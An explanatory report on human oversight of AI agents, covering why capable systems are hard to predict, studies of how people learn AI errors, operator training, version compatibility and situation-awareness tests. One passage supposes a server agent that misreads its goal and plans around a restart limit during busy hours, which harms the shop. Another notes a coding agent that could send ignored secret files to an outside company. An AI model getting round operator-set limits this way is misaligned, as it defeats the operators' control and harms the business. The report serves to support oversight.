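In an essay on the site Read the Sequences, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he knows where they will end up. Similarly, he can expect the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov to win a game without knowing the moves, because he knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve and how strong a player he is.

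*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, explains why a weaker player cannot predict all of a stronger player's moves. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers were weaker players than the program, so they could not have predicted every move, but they knew it would try to win. Yampolskiy (2019) claims to have proved more generally that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than people.

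Better planning can make an agent's next action harder to predict even as it makes the outcome easier to predict. Suppose a new version of the server agent plans better than the old one and finds that it can patch an order database at noon if it first moves the customers to a spare server. The service operator would have waited until night, so she doesn't foresee the noon restart. But she can be surer than before that the agent will patch the database by 6 p.m.

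The argument rules out predicting every action exactly, but an operator may still predict most of them, because even a brilliant player has only one sensible move in many positions. She may also recognise a good plan when she sees it, which is usually easier than finding one. If an agent announces the noon restart an hour ahead, she has time to check the spare server. Arbital adds that the argument may not hold in very simple, closed domains. In noughts and crosses, for example, people already know the best play, so no opponent can be too clever to predict.

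### Surprises from skill and surprises from error

Arbital also describes a hypothetical program called RandomBlue. A spectator assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. She is equally unsure of the next move whichever program is playing, yet she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A move she thought unlikely probably has an advantage she missed if Deep Blue makes it, but is probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

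When an agent does something odd, its operator doesn't know whether it has found a better plan or misread the inventory. *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* (Saßmannshausen and Wagener, 2026), a theoretical review, describes language models as combining superhuman performance on some tasks with brittle and often opaque failures on others. An agent that patches a server on Monday and fails on an identical one on Tuesday is unpredictable because it is unreliable, not because it is too clever for its operator to follow. Fixing such a fault involves no tradeoff, since it makes the agent both more capable and easier to predict.

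Limiting what a system can do is another way to avoid the trade-off. A beginner can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but she knows it won't reach out and knock the board over, as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out. That limit doesn't make the program play any worse.

In general, a limit reduces an agent's usefulness by as much as the forbidden actions would have been worth. Suppose the server agent could patch 3 of the 600 servers only by creating an account with wider rights. If the company forbids this, people have to patch those three by hand, which might take an hour, but the operators no longer have to worry about a surprise that could do real damage. Having the agent patch servers in alphabetical order would also make it more predictable, but it might slow the agent down every night and would prevent hardly any harm.

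### What people expect after seeing one answer

People decide which tasks to give a system partly by generalising from what they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, show how this can make a more capable model worse to use. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the second model solve some hard problems gives it all her mathematics, including the single-variable calculus it can't do.

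If there are 100 questions of each type, she gives the first model 100 questions, and it gets them all right. She gives the second model 300, and it gets 100 wrong. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question, but if a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a right one does good, using it does her more harm than good.

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to find out how people generalise. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered another question and could revise their estimates. The survey produced 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

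For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people didn't change their estimate. So Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used more of those as the survey went on. BERT learned to predict people's revisions fairly well. It predicted that people would revise their estimates after 46 per cent of wrong answers and 32 per cent of right ones.

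Vafa and colleagues then put 500 pairs of questions to eight language models and used BERT to estimate what people would have expected. If *b* is the estimated belief that the model will answer correctly, a right answer earns *b* points and a wrong one earns α(1 − *b*). The weight α is larger for more cautious users, and is 99 for someone who uses a model only when she is at least 99 per cent sure it will answer correctly. The final score is the points earned divided by the most the model could have earned with the same right and wrong answers.

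| How sure the user must be | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | **0.569** |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | **0.408** |
| 95% | **0.393** | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| 99% | **0.392** | 0.381 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored highest at the first two levels and lowest at the last. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes are costly, more capable models can do worse on the cases people choose to give them.

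The test shows only that GPT-4's failures were about as hard to foresee as those of Alpaca, a much weaker model. At a weight of 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. GPT-4's 0.379 means, roughly, that people would have given it a 62 per cent chance of answering correctly on the questions it failed. For Alpaca, the figure is 61 per cent, and with 500 pairs the difference may be due to chance. The score also does not account for how often a model fails. If GPT-4 failed 30 questions in 100 and Alpaca failed 60, people using Alpaca would still be misled about twice as often.

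Some of the failures would have surprised almost anyone. Llama-2 calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It kept track of three people swapping positions in a football team but failed on a nearly identical puzzle. In both cases, participants who had seen the right answer became more confident that Llama-2 would also answer the question it got wrong correctly.

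All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, and both models and people's expectations of them have changed since. Participants also saw only one answer, from a model the survey didn't name. An operator who has watched the same agent for months has much more information for predicting what it will do.

### Errors that people can learn

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people learn where a system fails if they work with it for long enough. Participants played a game in which an imaginary AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. They could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or press a button that found the correct answer but paid nothing. They could not judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin made mistakes.

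In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One participant learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She needed about 45 rounds to work out that colour didn't matter, and after that she played almost perfectly.

Participants earned more when a single pattern described Marvin's errors than when there were two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more features. Their choices still improved steadily when the errors were partly random, with Marvin wrong on only 70 or 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the pattern but always right on the rest.

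Participants learned very little when Marvin made mistakes in 85 per cent of the cases that fitted the pattern and 15 per cent of those that didn't. The share who made the best choice stayed close to half. This may be partly because they had less to gain. Accepting Marvin's answer outside the pattern now earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16) instead of 4.

Each condition had only 25 participants. Bansal and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring quarter to filter out people who weren't trying, which may make learning look easier than it is. More recent evidence may be limited too. *Navigating AI Errors*, a human factors paper published in July 2026, states in its abstract that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

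If the result holds for real work, operators could learn to expect a regular failure, such as the server agent's trouble with old databases, much as participants learned about the small circles.

### Training a system for its team

Developers could also take the operator into account when they train a system. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, did this for a person who either accepts a system's answer or solves the case herself. A right decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses β points, and solving a case costs her λ points of effort. If she is right with probability *a*, she should accept the system's answer whenever its confidence is at least

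*a* − λ / (1 + β)

An operator who always solves cases correctly might earn one point for a correct answer and lose one for a mistake, with half a point taken off whenever she solves a case herself. She should then accept the AI's recommendation at 75 per cent confidence or more. If a mistake loses five points, the threshold rises to about 92 per cent.

When the system's confidence is below the threshold, the operator ignores its answer, so its accuracy makes no difference. Ordinary training still rewards the system for improving on those cases. Bansal and colleagues instead trained systems to maximise the team's expected score. These systems were less accurate on doubtful cases, but more of their answers were confident enough for the operator to accept.

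Bansal and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on six datasets, using two types of model for each. The new training raised expected points in ten of the twelve comparisons, but expected points depend on how confident the system is in the right answer. The simulated teams actually earned more points with the new training in only three comparisons, all on artificial data. On the real data, which covered loans, reoffending and hospital deaths, they earned fewer every time. For the hospital data, expected points rose from 0.69 to 0.76 per case while actual points fell from 0.80 to 0.77.

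The argument that the most accurate system need not be the best teammate is sound, but this experiment doesn't show that developers can yet train a better teammate. It also used a formula to simulate people, assuming that they were equally accurate on every case and believed whatever confidence the system stated.

On one set of credit data, the ordinary system was right 73 per cent of the time, yet the team's expected score was lower than if the person had solved every case alone. Training the system for the team gave it low confidence in every case, which left the person to solve them all. A company that measured only accuracy might have bought the ordinary system.

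### Chess partners

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) used chess to test more directly whether a weaker system can be a better partner. It paired strong chess programs with a weak one and had the pairs play against each other. The weak program, Maia, imitated human players who were better than only about a fifth of those on a popular chess site. In one version, a coin toss before each move decided which partner would make it, and the two could not consult. In another, called hand and brain, the strong partner chose which type of piece to move and Maia chose the move.

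The standard strong partner was Leela, a program far better than any human player. Hamade and colleagues built three alternatives that took Maia into account:

- One searched ahead using only Maia's own judgement of moves and positions.
- One simulated the next two moves, allowing for each possible result of the coin tosses.
- One was a version of Leela with further training on games between mixed pairs.

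All three programs did better than Leela as partners. In the coin-toss game, the program that simulated the next two moves scored 66.5 per cent against a team of Leela and another copy of Maia. A draw counts as half a win, so 50 per cent would be a tie. The same program scored only 14 per cent against Leela one-on-one at ordinary chess. In hand and brain, the program that used Maia's judgement did best, with about 60 per cent, although it scored only 0.5 per cent against Leela at ordinary chess.

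Hamade and colleagues also measured how much each move reduced a side's chance of winning. The 66.5 per cent program played slightly worse moves than Leela, losing an average of 1.37 percentage points per move compared with 1.16. But its weaker partner, Maia, lost 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 when paired with Leela. Maia's moves improved by four times as much as the stronger partner's worsened.

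Some of that gap came from all three programs setting traps for the other side's Maia, not from helping their partners. The version of Leela with extra training showed no clear sign of helping its own Maia. An agent that maintains servers has no weak opponent to trap, so it would probably gain less from a similar design.

The programs also had to be adapted to their partner. When Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with imitations of 23 individual players, without adapting the simulating program to each one, that program's typical score fell to 53.3 per cent. Programs adapted to Maia lost when they played with a weak partner that worked on completely different principles. None of the partners was a person, but the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he plays hand and brain with weaker players, he often picks a move that suits his partner over the best one.

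Being easy for the partner to follow was not enough by itself. When Maia played hand and brain without a strong partner, and so faced no unexpected choices from its own side, it scored only 40 per cent against the pair that included Leela.

The coin toss resembles an operator having to take over an agent's work without warning. Suppose the server agent can move a database in one complicated operation that takes an hour, or in six 15-minute steps that each leave the shop working. The single operation is faster if nothing goes wrong. But if the operator has to stop the agent after 40 minutes, she can continue the slower plan from its third step, while the single operation may leave her with a half-moved database she doesn't know how to repair.

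### Choosing between two systems

Suppose a company can buy one of two systems. System A handles 90 per cent of cases correctly, but nobody can tell which ones it gets wrong. System B handles only 80 per cent correctly, but its failures follow a pattern. The operator takes over the failures she recognises and gets 95 per cent of those right.

If she recognises every failure, the team with System B is right in 80 + 20 × 0.95 = 99 per cent of cases. If she recognises a share *r* of them, the team's accuracy is

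0.80 + 0.20 × 0.95 × *r*

This is higher than System A's 90 per cent once *r* is more than about 53 per cent.

The calculation assumes that she notices a failure before it does harm, that all mistakes are equally bad, and that she never takes over a case System B would have got right. It also ignores how much of her time each option takes. On that basis, she should do everything herself unless she recognises at least 79 per cent of failures, because she is right 95 per cent of the time without either system.

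Another assumption is that she is as good at the cases System B fails as at any others, but those cases may well be harder. If she gets only 70 per cent of them right, she has to recognise 71 per cent of the failures for the team to match System A. If she gets fewer than half right, the team can't match System A even if she recognises every failure.

False alarms mainly take up her time. They reduce accuracy only a little, because she handles most of the cases she takes over needlessly as well as System B would have. In the table below, she spends 1 minute looking at each of 100 cases and 10 minutes on each case she takes over. The last column shows what System A would achieve if she spent the same total time redoing randomly chosen cases.

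| Failures recognised | Good cases taken over needlessly | Her time | Accuracy with B | Accuracy with A, same time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 300 min | **99.0%** | 91.5% |
| 80% | 10% | 340 min | **94.8%** | 91.7% |
| 60% | 20% | 380 min | 90.6% | **91.9%** |
| 40% | 30% | 420 min | 86.4% | **92.1%** |

In the third row, she recognises more than 53 per cent of failures and the team is more accurate than System A on its own. But the company would do better with System A if she spent those 380 minutes redoing its work. Accounting for her time this way raises the break-even point from 53 to 58 per cent, even without false alarms.

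The company also has to decide whether fewer mistakes are worth the time. In the second row, the team makes 5.2 mistakes in 100 cases, compared with 10 for System A alone. She spends 340 minutes to prevent 4.8 mistakes, or about 71 minutes for each. That time is very well spent if a mistake means a lost database, but not if it means a badly worded reply that takes five minutes to correct.

The share of failures the operator recognises matters most, and the company can't learn it from a product description. To measure it, the company would have to mix known failures into her ordinary work and count how many she catches while working at her normal speed.

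### If systems keep getting better

One objection is that predictability will matter less as systems improve, because operators have little need to predict failures that hardly ever happen. The calculation partly supports this. If System A were right 99 per cent of the time, the operator of System B would have to recognise every failure just to match it, and would still spend 300 minutes on every 100 cases. GPT-4's higher scores with less cautious users and Maia's defeat when it played alone also support the objection.

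Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that higher success rates have so far brought only small gains in reliability. A system that is right 99 per cent of the time can still do more harm than a less accurate one if its rare failures are much worse.

Yudkowsky's prediction about Kasparov also depends on knowing what Kasparov wants. The rules of chess make his goal clear, but an agent can misunderstand its instructions. If the server agent treats "patch everything by 6 p.m." as more important than keeping the shop open, better planning will help it get around obstacles, including the limit on restarts during busy hours. Greater capability then makes a bad outcome more likely. An operator who has stopped trying to predict the agent's actions because it nearly always succeeds may not notice the misunderstanding until the shop is down.

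Updates that improve a system can also change where it fails. Bansal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which updating to a more accurate system made teams perform worse, because the new system made mistakes where people had learned to trust the old one.

Suppose the old version of the server agent fails to patch 30 of the 600 servers, all of them old databases. The operators have learned to assign people to those, so every server gets patched. The new version fails on only 12, but these are recently added web servers that the old version patched. Until the operators notice, people keep checking the old databases while the 12 web servers stay unpatched.

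## Training operators and keeping their knowledge current

The operators in the last example kept checking the old databases because they had learned to do so with the previous version of the agent. Training has to give operators an accurate mental model of the system and correct it each time the system changes.

### Four ways to learn a system

People learn how a system behaves from instruction, from watching it work, from explanations of what it did, and from practice.

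Instruction is the quickest way to teach fixed limits. In ten minutes, a new service operator can learn that the server agent may not restart the payment system and cannot see customer traffic, which she might not discover in months of watching it. But instruction covers only what its author knew and chose to include. Boeing, for example, left MCAS out of its instruction for pilots. People also fail to use what they have learned, like the pilots who could describe the autothrottle's modes but had not realised that it was controlling thrust.

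Operators who watch an AI system work learn what it usually does, including habits that nobody wrote down, but they learn little about rare events. If an agent mishandles one job in 200, an operator who watches 100 jobs has about a 61 per cent chance of seeing no failure. Operators may also misread what they see. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand whose task was to grasp a ball, and sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it.

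An operator needs to know why a system acted as it did to predict what it will do in cases she hasn't seen. An explanation can provide the cause, but it usually covers only one decision, and the reason a language model gives for an action may not be the actual cause.

Through practice, operators learn to recognise a situation and act on it in the time they have, and they find out what they would have got wrong. What they learn depends on what the exercises contain, as a study of simulated Mars landings shows. In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2022) had 90 people decide whether to land a probe, with advice from a computer. Everyone had to reach a set standard in six practice rounds before starting the ten that counted.

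Some participants saw only charts of the proposed flight path, while others also saw the conditions behind it, such as dust storms near the landing site. Before the computer revealed its advice, the judgments of those who knew the conditions tended to match it 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 85 per cent for the rest. The less informed participants then changed their minds more often to match the computer. Srivastava and colleagues call this over-reliance, but the computer was always right, so changing their minds was the correct decision. The study is evidence that people judge better when they know the conditions, although it gave participants no practice at catching a bad recommendation.

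### Whether explanations help people predict

An explanation can seem convincing without helping anyone predict what a system will do next. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) measured the two separately. They had 32 students predict the outputs of models that judged whether a film review was positive or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case and the model's output, and predicted the output for an edited version of the case, first without an explanation and then with one. The model was wrong on half of the cases, so students couldn't succeed just by working out the right answer.

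The study compared five kinds of explanation:

- **LIME** lists the words or values that influenced the output, with a weight for each.
- **Anchor** gives a condition under which the model nearly always produces the same output.
- **Prototype** shows a similar case that the model relied on.
- **Decision boundary** shows a series of small edits that would change the output.
- **Composite** combines the other four.

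The table shows how many percentage points students' accuracy changed once they had explanations. The first two result columns and the last two sort the same answers differently.

| | Reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
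| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, about one would be significant by chance even if explanations never helped. But most margins of error were around ten points, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of five.

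Some explanations didn't show what would change the model's output. In one case, the model had rated a review positive, and Anchor's condition for that rating was that the review contained the word "bittersweet". The edited review replaced that word with "teary", so the condition no longer applied, and students couldn't tell from it that the rating would change to negative. An operator has the same difficulty if she learns why the agent restarted one server but not what would have prevented the restart.

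Students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted the model's behavior better when they gave higher ratings. The composite explanations were among the best rated but did not clearly improve predictions. A company that chooses its training material by asking operators what they found helpful could therefore choose material that doesn't help them predict what the system will do.

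### Easier to predict but no easier to correct

People who can predict what a system will do may still miss its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which about 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In the first experiment, the model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. The versions gave the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so they differed almost only in how the model was presented.

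Participants who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. However, on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than participants who saw eight features and no formula. Following the model would have made their estimates more accurate on average.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The second experiment used typical US prices instead of New York ones and had the same result.

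This is surprising, because the formula showed the cause of the mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that participants were too busy with the numbers to notice the odd layout, and the later experiments support this. In the third, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

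An operator could use the same remedy by deciding whether a restart is safe before reading the agent's reasons. This takes time, so it suits the few decisions that could do serious damage.

### When a language model explains itself

Researchers have adapted the counterfactual test to language models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the basic design. A predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and predicts the model's new answer with and without the model's explanation. The difference in accuracy measures how much the explanation helps. The predictor can be a person or another AI model, but the results for one don't carry over to the other.

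Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested how well people could predict GPT-4's answers, using 50 yes-or-no questions with seven variations each. For instance, after learning how a "robot" (GPT-4) had answered whether a cheetah could outrun a car, a participant might have to predict its answer about a sports car. Participants predicted its answers better when they could read its explanations, and their written comments also suggested that the explanations had helped. This is encouraging, but short factual questions are much simpler than an agent's work, and GPT-4 is an old model.

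Hong and Roth also used two AI models as predictors. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15. The stronger model was already more accurate without explanations, so it had less room to improve. The predictors could also judge that they had too little information to infer an answer, so part of the improvement may have come from guessing more often.

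*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reported less favourable results for unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended requests, which are closer to what an operator needs to foresee. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help five AI predictors. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse. The trained models' accounts of what would change their behaviour were confident and specific but often wrong. If people react in the same way, such explanations could harm an experienced operator's predictions more than a newcomer's, but the experiment did not test people.

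Scores from AI predictors can also be misleading. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how programs would sort texts into categories. The programs were wrong on half the test cases, so always predicting the correct category would score 50 per cent. Yet predictors given only the task and the category names scored above 70 per cent on several sets of texts. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

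The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference either. When the categories were dentist, physician and surgeon, one method associated dentists with words such as "teeth", and another used words such as "professor". The predictors' average score was the same with both. When the category names were hidden, the highest-scoring explanations were ones that gave the names away. Poché and colleagues therefore recommend using several predictors and more cases that the program gets wrong. A company that tests training material on a language model, because it is cheaper than testing it on operators, may learn mostly about the model's prior knowledge.

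Most of these tests use outputs that are easy to score. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to longer texts. Explanations improved predictions about news summaries but left a lot of room for improvement on medical suggestions. The method may suit tasks that depend on skill better than tasks that depend on knowledge.

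### Choosing what to practise on

Operators have limited time for training, and a random sample of an agent's work is mostly routine successes. Three kinds of example are more useful.

Operators should practise the situations where the choice of action matters most, even if those situations have never happened. An analyst can rank situations by subtracting the harm done by the best action from the harm done by the worst plausible one. If the agent restarts an unused test server at the wrong moment, nobody notices, so the difference is close to zero. If it restarts order database 2 at noon while the standby is down, the shop stops selling, so the difference is large.

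**Boundary cases** are pairs of nearly identical situations in which the agent behaves differently. For example, the agent might ask which accounts to remove when a ticket says "nobody uses" them, but delete 40 without asking when a ticket says "nobody has used them since June". Seeing these two tickets together teaches the operator more about when the agent asks than seeing many tickets of either kind.

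A trainer can inject failures into a copy of the company's systems, for example by giving the agent an inventory that wrongly lists a live server as retired. The operator then has to notice the mistake, stop the agent and repair the damage. The trainer should vary the failures, or operators will learn the exercise instead of the system. Operators also need to know the agent's real failure rate, because someone who has practised on cases that go wrong half the time may distrust an agent that fails once in 200 jobs.

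The experiments indirectly support such a selection. In the apartment study, participants practised on ten examples that covered the model's usual range of errors, but this did not prepare them for odd layouts. For a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, their estimates were worse than those of people who had no model at all. A note pointing out what was unusual helped, although participants saw it when making their decision, not during earlier training. In the game with the imaginary AI Marvin, people learned to recognise a regular failure by encountering it repeatedly and losing money each time.

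Training sets should probably be small. Some of Hase and Bansal's students found it hard to remember what they had learned from just 16 examples, which they could not look at while predicting.

None of these experiments compared different selections of examples. A company with enough operators could do so by training half of them on random examples and half on chosen ones, then asking both groups to predict the agent's behaviour in the same new cases.

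### Whether better understanding means better oversight

Training designers often assume that people who know how a system works will supervise it better. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested this with an AI writing assistant. They showed 24 people a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and another 24 a nine-minute version that also explained how it produced its suggestions. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a job. The researchers put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

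People who saw the longer video understood the assistant better, but their letters contained more mistakes. They also accepted more flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the assistant may have made participants trust it too much.

The evidence for that is weak. In a pilot with eight people, the result was the opposite, as flawed suggestions made up 11 per cent of those accepted by people who knew how the assistant worked and 22 per cent of those accepted by the others. In the main study, two-thirds of the short-video group were native English speakers, compared with 42 per cent of the other group. The researchers found no sign that this difference explained which suggestions people accepted, but they did not report checking whether it explained mistakes in the finished letters. Their analysis of accepted suggestions was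 also exploratory and did not correct for testing several measures.

The study shows that general knowledge of a system may not help with a particular supervision task. The longer video explained where suggestions came from but did not teach participants to check a suggestion's grammar before accepting it. Participants in both groups had noticed that the assistant made mistakes. A lesson on how language models predict text would probably do just as little for the service operator, who needs to know that the agent often fails on old databases and how to check them.

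Some misconceptions do lead directly to harm. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a workshop, give the example of a .gitignore file, which lists files that version-control software should leave out, often because they contain passwords. A user who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read those files may unknowingly let it send them to an outside company. One sentence of instruction would correct this belief, but only if the trainer knows that people hold it.

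People may also base their mental model on something familiar. For *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people at Microsoft who developed tools with several AI agents. The interviewees thought of the agents as teams, with roles such as assistant and reviewer. They also described errors that spread from one agent to the next and agents that got stuck in unproductive loops.

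Comparing the agents to a team makes it easier to remember which agent does what, but it can also mislead an operator into assuming that a reviewer agent is as independent as a human reviewer. Naik and colleagues did not test how well their interviewees supervised the agents, so it is unclear whether the comparison helped or hurt. Training could use the comparison and include an exercise in which the reviewer agent approves an obvious mistake.

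### Why an update invalidates knowledge

Everything an operator has learned from watching and practice is about the version she worked with. Rismani and colleagues point out that updates and retraining can quickly make a mental model outdated. Instructions about permissions may still be accurate after an update, because ordinary software enforces those permissions, but the operator's knowledge of where the model fails may be out of date without any signal to tell her so.

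In 2019 Bansal and colleagues proposed a compatibility score that measures part of this problem. It is the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Suppose a company tests both versions on the same 100 cases:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
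| Old version right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The new version is more accurate, with 85 cases right instead of 80. But those 85 include only 70 of the original 80, so its compatibility is 70 / 80 = 0.875. It fails on the other ten, where operators had learned to trust the system.

Before the update, an operator who had learned to handle the 20 old failures herself got all 100 cases right. If she carries on in the same way afterward, she misses the ten new failures and gets only 90 right. She also wastes time on 15 cases that no longer need her. Once she learns the new pattern, she can get all 100 right again with less work than before.

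A high score can hide a serious problem. In the earlier example, the old server agent patched 570 of the 600 servers, and the new one patched all but 12 of those. Its compatibility is 558 / 570, or about 0.98, but all 12 failures are on servers that nobody checks. The score also counts every case equally, so losing a test server lowers it as much as losing the customer database.

If an agent's results vary from run to run, the company also needs a baseline. Suppose the agent succeeds in 90 per cent of attempts at every task, independently of earlier attempts. Two runs of the same version would then have a compatibility of about 0.9. The company should therefore compare two runs of the old version before it attributes a low score to the new one.

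### What to do at an update

Before switching to a new version of the agent, the company runs the old and new versions several times on the same tasks in a copy of its systems. The tasks should include the operators' training examples, which they know best. The most important result is the list of tasks that the old version handled reliably and the new one doesn't. Someone then looks for what those tasks have in common. The comparison should also cover behaviour that operators rely on even when the task succeeds, such as whether the agent still asks before it deletes an account.

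Edited instructions and new tools need the same comparison. Software can run it automatically, so people only have to examine the differences. If a provider can replace the model without warning, the company needs an agreement that keeps the old version available until the comparison is finished.

**An update notice should tell operators what changed, in enough detail for them to act on it.** "Improved reliability" is too vague. A useful notice would read, "The agent now patches the old databases, so you can stop assigning people to them. It fails on web servers added since August. Check those every evening." New failures should be the most prominent, since operators have no reason to look for them. The notice should also list the rules that haven't changed, so that operators don't start to doubt everything they know.

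Operators **retrain** by practising on a mix of the new failures and cases that used to fail but now succeed. They have to unlearn the old pattern as well as learn the new one, and they may keep checking the databases out of habit after the notice. Trainers should remove examples that no longer match the agent's behaviour.

The company retests operators by asking them to predict what the new version will do in cases they did not practise on, including some of the kind it has started to fail. Until they can do this correctly, the company can keep the old version running or require approval for the tasks that changed. If nobody can find a pattern in the new failures, more training won't help operators foresee them, and the company has to check all the affected work or stop giving the agent those tasks.

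## Testing whether operators know what the system is doing

An operator may correctly predict an agent's next action without knowing what the agent changed an hour ago or why it is waiting. A company therefore has to test several kinds of knowledge, and also whether operators act on what they know.

There is no standard test of whether operators know what a system is doing. According to *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), buyers often require new systems to maintain operators' awareness, but testers have no single agreed way to measure it. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) combined 14 earlier reviews and counted 38 tools, most of them with little evidence behind them.

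### Freezing the simulation

The tool with the most evidence is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed for simulators. Moens and colleagues recommend following the published procedure closely:

1. The tester writes questions that cover all three levels of situation awareness, usually from a goal-directed task analysis.
2. The operator practises in three to five trial runs.
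3. She then supervises the system in a simulator. At a random moment, at least three minutes in, the tester freezes the simulation and hides the displays.
4. She answers about 10 to 15 questions in no more than two minutes.
5. The simulation resumes. The tester freezes it two or three times in all, three to six minutes apart.
6. The tester compares her answers with the true situation at each freeze and scores each level separately.

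Each level needs a separate score because an operator who knows every current fact but can't predict what happens next could still score 70 per cent overall.

Endsley also wrote the reviews that supply the evidence for SAGAT's validity, though the studies they cover came from many authors and fields. Across 152 studies in which researchers expected awareness to differ between conditions, for example because of a new display, SAGAT detected a difference in 85.5 per cent. In the 64 studies that used the method as intended, the figure was 94 per cent. These figures may be too favourable, since researchers are more likely to publish a study that found what they expected.

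Critics say that freezing the simulation tests memory, because the operator has to recall things she could normally look up. In 1995 Endsley reported two studies in which neither the interruptions nor the limits of memory distorted the results. A later meta-analysis found no link between SAGAT scores and working memory.

That deals with the worry that people with good memories score higher, but it leaves another problem. Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) point out in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic* that being aware sometimes means knowing where to look. An air traffic controller doesn't have to memorise an aircraft's call sign if she can find it immediately.

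For the server agent, the criticism applies to some facts more than others. The service operator can look up how many servers still lack a patch. But she should know without looking that the agent has stopped skipping the checkout servers, because otherwise nothing would prompt her to check. Hiding the displays is a suitable way to test whether she knows facts of this second kind.

### Asking while the work continues

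Durso and colleagues developed an alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which leaves the displays on. They tried it on 12 experienced controllers who worked as instructors. During a half-hour simulation, a phone line at the controller's desk rang six times. When the controller picked up, an experimenter read a question with two possible answers and started a timer. Three questions were about the present, such as which of two aircraft was lower, and three were about the future, such as whether two aircraft would get in each other's way.

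The main measure is how long the controller takes to answer. A controller who already knows the answer, or knows exactly where to find it, should respond faster than one who has to search.

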